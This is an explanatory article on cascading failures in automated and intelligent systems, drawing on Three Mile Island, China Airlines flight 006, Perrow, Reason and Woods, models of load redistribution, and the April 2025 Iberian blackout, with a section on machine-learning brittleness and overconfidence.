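# Cascading failure of intelligent systems in high-stakes operations, and how combined difficulties amplify one another

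## What a cascading failure is

In a cascading failure, the breakdown of one part of a system causes other parts to break down in turn. Power grids, stock markets and cloud computing services have all failed this way, sometimes within minutes and after years of good service. Many such systems are intelligent, meaning they sense, decide and act with little human input. Some intelligent systems, such as autopilots and automatic circuit breakers, follow fixed rules, while others, such as driverless cars, use machine learning. Many of the best-documented failures occurred in fixed-rule systems, which engineers have operated and investigated for much longer.

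Conventional automation of that kind, supervised by human operators, ran the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, when two pumps in the secondary cooling loop stopped. The cause was probably a leak of perhaps a cup of water that produced a false control signal, according to a university course's *Book Review* of the best-known study of the accident. The reactor began to heat up. Emergency pumps started automatically, but they were pumping against valves that maintenance workers had shut two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. The rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had shut, because the light responded to the command to close and not to the valve's position. These four failures fell within the first thirteen seconds. The valve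 vented cooling water for 140 minutes, until a third of it was gone. Meanwhile the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted, as the sociologist Charles Perrow recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*.

The false signal was the trigger, the event that sets off a failure. The closed valves were a latent fault, a defect that does no harm until particular conditions arise; they had made no difference for two days. The automatic start of the emergency pumps was a failover, a transfer of work from a failed part to a working one, but the closed valves made it ineffective. Margin is how much more demand a system can handle, so a power line carrying 700 megawatts with a limit of 1,000 has a margin of 300. When margin runs short, operators can use load shedding, which means deliberately refusing or dropping some demand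 to serve the rest, as when a grid operator blacks out a few districts to keep the others supplied.

### Cascade, common cause and coincidence

Two failed parts, A and B, look the same from outside whether they failed through a cascade, a common cause or a coincidence. In a cascade, A's failure causes B to fail. In a common-cause failure, one flaw or event breaks both, without either affecting the other. In a coincidence, the two fail separately at the same time.

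ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, makes similar distinctions. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes its definition of a cascading failure, in which one element of an item makes other elements of that item fail. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* glossary defines a common-cause failure as one that results from a single event or root cause. These two types make up what the standard calls dependent failures. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* quotes the mathematical test for them, which is that the probability of both parts failing does not equal the product of their separate probabilities. If A and B each fail independently on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. If A's failure makes B fail half the time, both will fail on one day in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

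As a cascade proceeds, each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. Dobson takes this as the characteristic feature of cascades in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*. Winter Storm Uri in Texas in February 2021 is an example involving physical infrastructure. According to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*, the failure began in natural gas production and spread to gas-fired power stations, then to the wider grid, the water system and the petrochemical industry. However, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) gives a severe storm as its example of a common cause, so any power station that the cold disabled directly would count as a common-cause failure.

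Real accidents often mix the three. At Three Mile Island, one round of maintenance had disabled both emergency pumps, which was a common cause. The relief valve happened to stick open while the pumps were disabled, which was a coincidence. The loss of cooling raised the pressure, and the open relief valve led to a melted core, which was a cascade. Each calls for a different remedy. A spare copy of a part protects well against coincidence, but it is useless against a flaw that both copies share, and in a cascade the spare may be the next part to fail.

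### Three courses a failure can take

Failures also differ in how suddenly performance falls. Suppose a computer service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,100. If its performance declines gradually, it answers 1,000 and turns away 100. If it collapses suddenly, it accepts all 1,100 and finishes almost none in time. A sudden collapse is called brittleness when it is caused by events beyond what the system was built to handle.

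In a worse case, demand drops back to 800, comfortably within capacity, but the service still finishes almost nothing because its users' software keeps resending the requests that failed. This is a metastable failure, an overload that a feedback loop sustains at a level of demand the system could normally handle. It continues after the trigger is removed, until somebody breaks the loop.

### Perrow's normal accidents

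Three Mile Island led Perrow to develop a general theory of which systems are prone to such disasters. *Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) gives two conditions that make a system prone to them.

The first is interactive complexity, which means that failures in separate parts can combine in ways that no designer planned and that operators cannot at first understand. Perrow's example is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a conventional ship under human command, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place, and too deep. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. The cargo affected the engine room because the two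 were close together, though nobody had meant them to be connected.

Tight coupling is the other condition. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, there is little slack, and substitutes exist only if someone designed them in. *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of a dam, which is easy to understand, but nobody can isolate a component that fails, and others fail after it. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can withdraw a bad decision.

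When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, complexity produces an unexpected problem and coupling spreads it before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. He uses "normal" to describe a property of the system, not how often such accidents happen: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, and according to Perrow, the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone.

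Perrow is pessimistic because the usual remedy, adding backups and safety devices, also adds parts that can interact. He also argues that these systems place conflicting demands on an organisation. Tight coupling requires central command, since only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires letting the people on site use their own judgment, since only they can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both, and concludes that society should abandon, scale back or redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe.

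The theory explains fewer accidents than its fame suggests. Perrow concedes that Chernobyl, Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents, since people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. Ordinary component failures, which Perrow regards as preventable, are far more common than system accidents.

### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason focused more on the faults already present in a system than on the type of system. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) compares these faults to pathogens that live in a body and cause disease only in combination with something else. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) presents the better-known Swiss cheese comparison. A hazardous system has several layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and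 procedures, and each layer resembles a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through all of them.

Some holes come from active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and these are mostly short-lived. Others come from what Reason calls latent conditions, a wider category than latent faults because it includes understaffing and time pressure. Designers and managers create these conditions, which can persist for years. Reason cites the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which found 387 root causes behind 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984. By Reason's calculation, operators initiated only about 8% of the causes, while most arose in maintenance or in decisions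 by management. Since nobody can foresee every trigger, Reason would concentrate on finding latent failures before a trigger occurs. Reason's 1990 paper describes the pathogen metaphor as "far from being a workable theory". The metaphor would lose its value if people could recognise latent failures only after an accident.

In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook argues that catastrophe requires several failures, because complex systems have so many defences that no single fault gets through. Each small failure is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient. Such systems therefore always run with some flaws present, kept going by backups and by people who work around the trouble, and Cook argues that it is a mistake to search for one "root cause" after an accident. The work is a list of eighteen short points, written as an internal note at a University of Chicago laboratory.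 Safety specialists often quote it, although no journal formally published it.

Cook offers no data, and the claim is partly true by construction, because only a combination of faults can defeat a system that has defences against each individual fault. The claim does not extend to systems without such defences. Perrow's dam, for example, can fail after one component fails. Applying Cook's rule to a particular system therefore requires checking whether a single fault can still defeat it.

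### The high-reliability reply

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports on fieldwork aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, part of a project that also covered air traffic control and the management of a Californian power grid. On the carriers, large crews worked with conventional machinery. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so, which should have made accidents likely, but the researchers found that constant retraining turned the ship into "one gigantic school" and kept people from growing complacent. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation period by two weeks, the risks to crew and equipment rose visibly.

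Their findings also bear directly on Perrow's trap, because they suggest that one organisation can be centralised and decentralised at different times. A carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flying at once under the proper circumstances, without asking a superior and without being punished for a wrong call. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarise the school's recommendations as agreement that safety ranks alongside performance, a culture of reliability, learning from accidents and near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

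Perrow reconstructs accidents, while the Berkeley group observed organisations at work. Both chose their cases by how they turned out. Bourrier (2011) points out that the Berkeley researchers decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable, so their studies cannot show how many others trained just as hard and failed anyway. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, an encouraging decline, but the counts are not adjusted for hours flown, and ships and aircraft changed greatly in between.

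Perrow's evidence has a similar weakness. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that his ratings of complexity and coupling may rest partly on a rough idea of how often each kind of system has accidents, which would make his argument circular. The ratings also predict accidents poorly. Commercial aircraft rank high on both scales but have a very low accident rate, while mining ranks fairly low and has always been dangerous. Another of their counterexamples, the chemical plant, fails because Perrow does rate chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled.

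Their criticism of the high-reliability school is more damaging. Air traffic control, the school's main example, is safe largely because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. The school's researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights. On this reading, the safe organisations support Perrow's diagnosis, because they are safe where coupling is loose. Redundancy is also less dependable than the school implies. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

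Leveson and colleagues argue that complexity and coupling belong to particular designs, and that engineers can usually choose how much of each to build in. Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in whole industries therefore does not hold. Engineers often accept more complexity and coupling than safety alone would recommend, because simple, loosely coupled designs tend to be less efficient. For example, the gap that an air traffic controller keeps between two aircraft provides a safety margin but reduces the number of aircraft that can use the same airspace.

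## Why performance holds and then drops suddenly

A system that corrects its own errors can keep performing well while its spare capacity runs out. Suppose a basement has a slow leak and an automatic pump that works just hard enough to keep the floor dry. The leak starts at 10 litres a minute and grows by 10 every hour. The pump can remove 60 litres a minute, so the floor stays dry for six hours while the spare capacity shrinks from 50 litres a minute to nothing. In the seventh hour, 70 litres a minute come in and water starts to collect at 10 litres a minute. Once the water reaches the motor, the pump stops, and the basement fills seven times as fast.

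Someone watching only the floor would have seen no change for six hours. By then the pump had reached saturation, the state in which a system or person has no capacity left to meet further demand. Saturation alone would have produced a slowly spreading puddle, but the rising water then disabled the pump and caused a sudden flood.

### China Airlines flight 006

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles with 274 people on board when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, partly because of slight wear in its fuel control. The engine flamed out at 10:12:42. Losing one engine at cruising height is not an emergency in a 747. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days, and both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on.

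A conventional fixed-rule autopilot was flying the aircraft. Thrust was higher on the left than on the right, so the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not use it. It could only hold the right wing up with the movable surfaces on the wings, and it could turn the control wheel no further than 22.9 degrees. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to hold the wings steady. Correcting without rudder also made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which added drag and slowed it more, so the correction itself helped use up the remaining wheel travel.

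The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), written by the US agency that investigates air accidents, show the sequence:

| Time | Control wheel, turned left | Autopilot's unused range | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 15.9° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 2.9° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | none | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | none | level |
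| 10:14:33 | 22° | almost none | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | captain disconnects autopilot | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds the table covers, the bank angle changed by about one degree while the autopilot used up its remaining control. Then the aircraft began to roll, slowly at first. After the captain disconnected the autopilot, the wheel returned to centre within about four seconds, which removed the correction while the thrust was still uneven. Over the next half minute the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet and made a full roll. The crew became disoriented in cloud and regained control at about 9,500 feet. The forces of the dive and recovery tore away large parts of the tail and two people were seriously injured, but everyone survived.

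The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The heading had drifted by only four degrees in almost three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the control wheel showed the pilots that the situation was getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, and it was not among the instruments he regularly checked.

Masking explains only part of the accident. From 10:13:58 the attitude indicator, which displays the aircraft's bank, showed a growing roll to the right. The captain was concentrating on the airspeed and missed it for 52 seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

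The autopilot had also reached its own limit, not the aircraft's. During the dive, the captain turned the wheel as far as 57 degrees to the left, more than twice the autopilot's range. Boeing's training manual told pilots who lost an engine with the autopilot engaged to adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred before disengaging the autopilot. That would have restored most of the autopilot's range and left the captain with an aircraft in balance. A later section covers what happens when people take over without such preparation.

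Compensation has made other incidents worse too. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), a set of seminar slides, summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The re-analysis found that when one automated system compensates for another's misbehaviour, it can put the aircraft into an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. Such compensation presumably works as intended on most flights, but the study covered only incidents and accidents, so it cannot show how often compensation prevents an accident.

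### Decompensation and graceful extensibility

*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, defines this kind of failure, called decompensation, as exhausting the capacity to adapt as challenges cascade. The term comes from medicine, where it describes a failing organ that can no longer compensate for disease. The danger is greatest when problems grow faster than the response to them. Woods and Branlat distinguish decompensation from two other patterns, in which groups work at cross-purposes or people cling to methods that used to work.

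All three can make a system brittle. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods describes the opposite of brittleness as graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch a system's performance beyond its usual limits by bringing in new resources, methods or priorities. Woods argues that every system needs some of this ability because resources are finite and the world changes, so every system will eventually meet an event outside its limits.

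On an ordinary busy night, staff in a hospital emergency room can treat more patients by rearranging their work. After a disaster with mass casualties, they need extra staff, space and diagnostic services from the rest of the hospital. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods says that no single unit can have enough capacity of its own, so neighbouring units must notice when one is close to saturation and be ready to help. He distinguishes this from robustness, which is preparation for known threats. NASA's Mission Control rehearsed many space emergencies in the Apollo era, and Woods thinks the main benefit was practice in working together on a problem that nobody had foreseen.

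People often supply this ability without anyone having planned for it. Woods argues in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that systems are more brittle than those responsible for them realise, but fail less often than their design would suggest because people fill the gaps. A good safety record may therefore reflect how well experienced staff improvise more than the quality of the machinery. A manager who sees only the record could conclude that those staff are unnecessary and remove the people who kept the system working.

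The theory can become circular, as can Perrow's ratings of complexity and coupling. Woods's working definition of brittleness is too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. If the only evidence that a system was brittle is that it collapsed, brittleness cannot explain the collapse. Woods's answer is to measure the risk of saturation in advance, by comparing a system's remaining capacity with what it needs for present and coming demands. Engineers can often measure the remaining capacity, but they have to forecast the coming demands, and forecasts miss the events that matter most to Woods. The measure is therefore more useful for a disturbance already under way, such as the growing imbalance on flight 006, than for a complete surprise.

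### Tuning for the expected

Woods describes what happens at a system's limits, and Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* suggests why the limits lie where they do. Designers put their limited resources where they expect trouble, which leaves the system exposed elsewhere.

Their model is a forest on a square grid, in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If the cell is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire destroys that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees after the fire:

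Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of cells planted and ⟨f⟩ is the average share burnt. If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with density until trees fill about 59% of the grid. Near that density, separate clumps of trees join into one that spans the forest. A single spark can then burn much of the forest, so planting more trees lowers the yield.

A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 on a 32-by-32 grid this way. The best layouts have small patches where sparks are common and large patches where they are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer solved a version of the model exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002). They found that in a two-dimensional forest the best patch area is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3, so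 where sparks are eight times as likely, patches should have a quarter of the area.

A smaller example shows the drawback of this arrangement. Suppose a forest has 60 plots in the north and 60 in the south, with enough firebreaks for twelve patches, and 95% of sparks land in the north. The best layout has ten patches of 6 plots in the north and two patches of 30 in the south. A spark then destroys an average of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 30 = 7.2 plots, compared with 10 if all twelve patches were the same size. If the climate changes and half the sparks land in the south, the average loss with this layout rises to 18 plots, while the loss with equal patches is still 10.

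Carlson and Doyle found the same sensitivity in their model. When they exposed a tuned forest to sparks that were equally likely everywhere, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak could also let a fire spread to the next patch. A randomly planted forest is not sensitive to either change, but its yield is much lower to begin with. Carlson and Doyle call the tuned condition highly optimised tolerance, because the system tolerates the disturbances its designer planned for and is hypersensitive to others. They suggest that power grids and computer networks share these features, since both withstand the loss of most single parts but can suffer huge failures from small, unexpected causes.

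They also warn that the model does not realistically represent any specific system, including a forest. Newman and colleagues support this warning. In their solution, the proportion of fires larger than a given size falls as that size to the power −3/2, but for real forest fires the measured power is about −1/2. Very large fires are therefore far more common than the model predicts, and something other than optimisation must account for much of the difference.

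Newman and colleagues' more important objection is that, in their model, a forester can avoid the largest losses while giving up little yield. They changed the forester's goal so that large losses counted disproportionately more than small ones, as they do for a person who buys insurance. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion to risk, and fires that destroyed the whole forest disappeared. They also expected such a forest to be more robust to flawed firebreaks and changed spark patterns, but left this as a conjecture.

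The twelve-patch example is consistent with their findings. With eight patches in the north and four in the south, the average loss under the expected pattern is 7.9 plots, only slightly worse than 7.2. When half the sparks land in the south, the average loss is about 11 plots instead of 18. Newman and colleagues caution that making a system safer could reduce performance more in other models. Still, good performance need not require extreme fragility, which can also result when a designer considers only the average loss.

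### Machine learning outside its training conditions

Training a machine-learning model also tunes it for expected conditions. The model is adjusted to minimize its average error over a large collection of examples, so common situations influence it more than rare ones, and situations missing from the collection have no direct influence. A vision system trained mostly on clear roads may therefore perform very well on them and poorly in snow.

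The model's stated confidence may not reveal the problem. A typical image classifier gives each of its labels a score, zᵢ, and converts it into a percentage by dividing e^(zᵢ) by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all the labels. For example, scores of 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car become 67%, 24% and 9%. The percentages always add up to 100%, so if the camera captures an overturned trailer, the classifier still has to divide all its confidence among those three labels.

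An unfamiliar image can also produce a confident answer instead of an even split. The percentages depend on the gaps between the scores, and in many networks these gaps can grow as inputs get further from the training data. If the scores were 6, 3 and 0, the classifier would report a pedestrian with 95% confidence. Training can teach a model to be suitably unsure about the kinds of examples in its training data, but it does not guarantee that the model will be less confident about other kinds. A high percentage is then no more informative than the level wings of flight 006, which looked normal until the autopilot had no control left.

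In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) attributes this kind of brittleness to machine learning being capable only of bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensory input. People also use top-down reasoning, which fills gaps using expectation and experience. For example, a driver who sees half a lane marking under snow infers where the rest of it runs. Without top-down reasoning, machine learning can do well at staying in a lane, where uncertainty is low, but it struggles to recognise a stop sign behind a branch and is weaker still when several signs contradict one another.

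Engineers often respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings doubts this can work, because every new sensor and every new condition requires more data, at great expense. She cites vision systems that failed to recognise a motorcycle lying on its side, and an experiment in which four small stickers made an algorithm misread a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. She also describes a driverless shuttle that crashed because it did not give way to a lorry backing slowly towards it, although the lorry's driver expected it to.

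These cases show that machine-learning systems can fail in situations that people find easy, but not how often, because Cummings selected them for being failures. The shuttle is also a weaker example than it appears. It could not drive in reverse, so it could not have backed away even if it had understood the lorry driver's intentions perfectly. The sticker experiment involved deliberate tampering, which is a harder test than ordinary bad weather and provides little evidence of how a system copes with snow.

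Cummings's broader claim has held up less well than her examples. In 2021 she expected that machine learning would remain unable to work out alternative plans in ambiguous traffic for the foreseeable future. Driverless taxis have since entered regular service in several American cities, where they negotiate with human drivers every day. Models trained on both images and text can also use the surroundings to identify a partly hidden sign. It is now hard to argue that machine learning cannot use context at all, but a particular model's use of context may still fail in conditions its developers did not test.

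Testing that narrower claim requires measuring the same model as conditions worsen, for example from dry roads to light snow to heavy snow. Brittleness would appear as a sharp drop in performance rather than a steady decline, which would leave time to slow down or stop. A fair test would also include human drivers or doctors, since they get worse in bad conditions too. It would also record whether the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Averaging across conditions can hide a sharp drop. Woods mentions a study of people working with AI support, which helped on some problems and did harm on others as their difficulty varied. Explanations from the AI did not improve the joint result. An average over all the problems could have made the system look simply helpful or useless.

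### Early warning

Since compensation hides trouble in the output, early warning has to come from the effort behind it. In the flooded basement, the floor gave no sign for six hours, but the pump's workload rose from a sixth of its maximum to the full amount. Control engineers have turned this idea into a number. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, use a quantity called capacity for manoeuvre, which for a single control is:

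c = 1 − |u| / u_max

Here u is how far the control has moved and u_max is the furthest it can go. A capacity of 1 means the whole range is free, and 0 means the control is saturated. With the autopilot's limit of 22.9 degrees as u_max, flight 006 had a capacity of 0.69 at 10:12:30, 0.13 at 10:13:10 and zero at 10:13:43. A warning at 0.13 would have come while the aircraft was still flying almost level, 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it.

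The control wheel had in effect been displaying this number, but the captain did not look at it. A gauge among the main instruments would have been easier to notice, but an alarm would probably have been better. Eraslan and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off, roughly, when the capacity's rate of change differs from its usual rate in normal flight by more than three standard deviations, which rarely happens in ordinary flying. This rule suits sudden damage to the aircraft, but a disturbance as gradual as the basement leak might never set off the alarm. A system exposed to slow changes would therefore also need an alarm for low capacity itself.

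Eraslan and colleagues tested two ways of using such information. In one, the pilot takes over from a simple autopilot after an alert. In the other, a more advanced autopilot keeps flying while the pilot watches the remaining capacity, estimates how badly the controls are affected, and decides how much performance to give up. An aircraft that follows its commanded path slightly less closely can keep more control in reserve for the next problem. This is a modest form of graceful extensibility, because the system gives up a less important goal to protect a more important one.

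In simulations with people at the controls, both arrangements reduced deviations from the commanded path and left more capacity in reserve. The evidence is encouraging but thin. The participants were one airline pilot with 2,600 hours of experience and several university students, all using a desktop screen and an ordinary joystick. In the takeover experiment, a sound told them when to act, so the result is better evidence for a well-timed alarm than for a gauge. The participants also knew something would go wrong, unlike a crew ten hours into a quiet flight.

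A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it before the margin is gone. In the Increment interview, Woods describes anaesthetists who were good at handling sudden overload in the operating room. They noticed small signs that a crisis had become more likely and prepared for it, even though the chance was still low. People who waited for definite proof faced a much bigger problem by the time they responded. The drawback of acting early is that many of the preparations turn out to be unnecessary, and people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

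Developers can add a separate measure to a machine-learning classifier that estimates how unfamiliar an input is. One method is to train several models for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Developers need to test this measure under changed conditions as carefully as the classifier itself, because models trained on the same examples may all make the same mistake, which would produce no disagreement and therefore no warning.

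## How one failure overloads the next

When a part fails, its work often moves to its neighbours and uses up some of their spare capacity. Suppose ten identical generators share a town's demand equally, and each can carry a load of up to 100. If one fails, the others immediately divide its share among themselves, and any generator that has to carry more than 100 also fails. The table shows the load on each surviving generator.

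| Starting load on each | After one failure | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 116.7, all fail |
| 85 | 94.4 | 106.3, all fail | | |
| 92 | 102.2, all fail | | | |

Starting at 70, the group survives three failures, although the third leaves it with no margin. Starting at 85, the second failure brings down the whole group, and starting at 92, the first one does. In general, n units with capacity C, each carrying a load L, can survive k failures if:

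k ≤ n(1 − L/C)

The right-hand side is the group's total spare capacity, expressed as a number of generators. At a load of 85 it is 1.5, so the group can lose one generator but not two.

The overload that starts a collapse can be small. At 92, the first failure leaves each survivor only 2.2% over its capacity. But when one of them fails, the other eight must carry 115 each, and after the next failure the remaining seven must carry 131 each. A group loaded at 92 also delivers 31% more than a group loaded at 70, so the more fragile arrangement looks more efficient until something fails.

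### The branching model

The ten generators behave the same way every time because they are identical. In a real network the margins differ and change from hour to hour, so a failure that stops at once on one day may spread widely on another. The branching model describes this with a single number, r, which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes r others on average, those cause r² between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is:

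1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The formula holds as long as r is below 1. Reducing r prevents the most failures when r is already close to 1. Cutting r from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the average from 100 failures to 10, while an equal cut from 0.50 to 0.41 reduces the average only from 2 to 1.7.

The average cascade can be much larger than a typical one. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of chance events. At r = 0.99, 37% of cascades end with the first failure and half involve no more than two, but a few are so large that the average is 100. The chance of at least 100 failures is below one in ten billion at r = 0.5, about 1.7% at 0.9 and about 7% at 0.99. An operator who looked only at ordinary incidents would see little difference between 0.9 and 0.99, even though cascades of at least 100 failures are about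 four times as likely at 0.99.

If each failure causes more than one further failure on average (r above 1), each round of failures tends to be larger than the one before. Many cascades still die out early by chance, but at r = 1.1 about 18% keep growing until few working parts are left.

### Critical loading

The value of r depends on how heavily loaded the network is. Dobson, Carreras and Newman modeled this relationship in *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (2005). In their model, each part starts with a random load, and each failure adds a small amount of load to every other part.

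For example, suppose a grid has 1,000 lines, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 500 megawatts, and each failed line puts an extra 0.25 megawatts on every other line. About one line in 2,000 has a margin that small, so each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures (r = 0.5). If demand grows until the margins range from 0 to only 250 megawatts, the same extra load causes twice as many failures and r reaches 1. The load at which r reaches 1 is the critical loading.

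Well below the critical loading, the chance of a cascade falls very quickly as its size increases. At the critical loading, the chance falls much more slowly, a pattern called a heavy tail. It is proportional to the cascade's size raised to the power −3/2, so a cascade of at least 1,000 failures is about a third as likely as one of at least 100. If the damage grows in proportion to the number of failures, the rare large cascades do more total harm than the common small ones.

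The sizes of real blackouts have a heavy tail too. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and colleagues found this in fifteen years of North American records, in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). They suggest that two opposing pressures keep a grid near its critical loading. Growing demand uses up margins, and engineers restore them after a large blackout.

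This explanation is plausible, but the heavy tail alone cannot establish it. Carlson and Doyle's forest model also produces a heavy tail, through careful tuning and without a critical point. Storms also vary greatly in size, and a large one can cause a large blackout with little cascading. Data on how r changes with load in a working grid would be better evidence than blackout sizes.

### Where the models mislead

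When a power line fails, its load moves to every other available path, and paths that resist alternating current less take more of it, whereas both models spread the extra load evenly. Suppose 900 megawatts flow between two cities, with 600 on a short route and 200 and 100 on two long detours. If the short route fails, the detours carry 600 and 300. The load has tripled on a line hundreds of kilometres from the fault, but it may barely change on a line next to the fault that serves different cities.

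The next failure can therefore occur far from the last one. In *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph That Is Not the Actual Grid Topology* (2017), Hines, Dobson and Rezaei map power lines by linking those whose failures tend to follow one another, whether or not the lines touch. An operator who isolates only the area around the first fault may leave the line most at risk connected.

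The branching model also assumes that r stays the same throughout a cascade. This assumption fails even in the simple example of the ten generators, where at a load of 85 the first failure causes no others and the second causes eight. An r estimated from many small incidents could be far too low for the rare incident that continues past the first few failures.

Another limitation is that parts can fail from causes other than overload. The largest European blackout of recent years, for example, began on a grid whose lines were carrying too little power.

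### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The intelligent systems involved were conventional protection devices, which disconnect equipment when a measurement crosses a set limit. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, appointed an expert panel to investigate. The panel's final report (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of power plants.

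Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long transmission line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of electricity and supplies it when it carries little.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines inside Spain, but these measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants held their reactive power at a fixed proportion of their output, so they did not absorb more as the voltage rose, and they absorbed less when they cut their output. Operators could connect coils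 that absorb reactive power, but only manually, and the final voltage rise took less than two minutes.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage on one side was too high, and the grid lost about 350 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing more than 700 megawatts. Within about two seconds, plants in several other provinces also disconnected, removing more than 900 megawatts.

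Each disconnection raised the voltage in two ways. The lost plant stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lightly loaded lines carried even less electricity, which made them supply more reactive power. The higher voltage then pushed other plants past their limits. As with the ten generators, each failure strained the equipment still running, but here it did so by raising voltage instead of adding load.

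The safety margin was also narrow, because Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts and plants could disconnect at 440. Most of continental Europe uses an upper limit of 420, which would have left a margin four times as wide. Some plants disconnected while the transmission grid was still within its voltage limits, either because the voltage was higher on their side of a transformer or because their protection was too sensitive. Each protection device responded to conditions at its own plant, regardless of how disconnecting it would affect the plants that remained.

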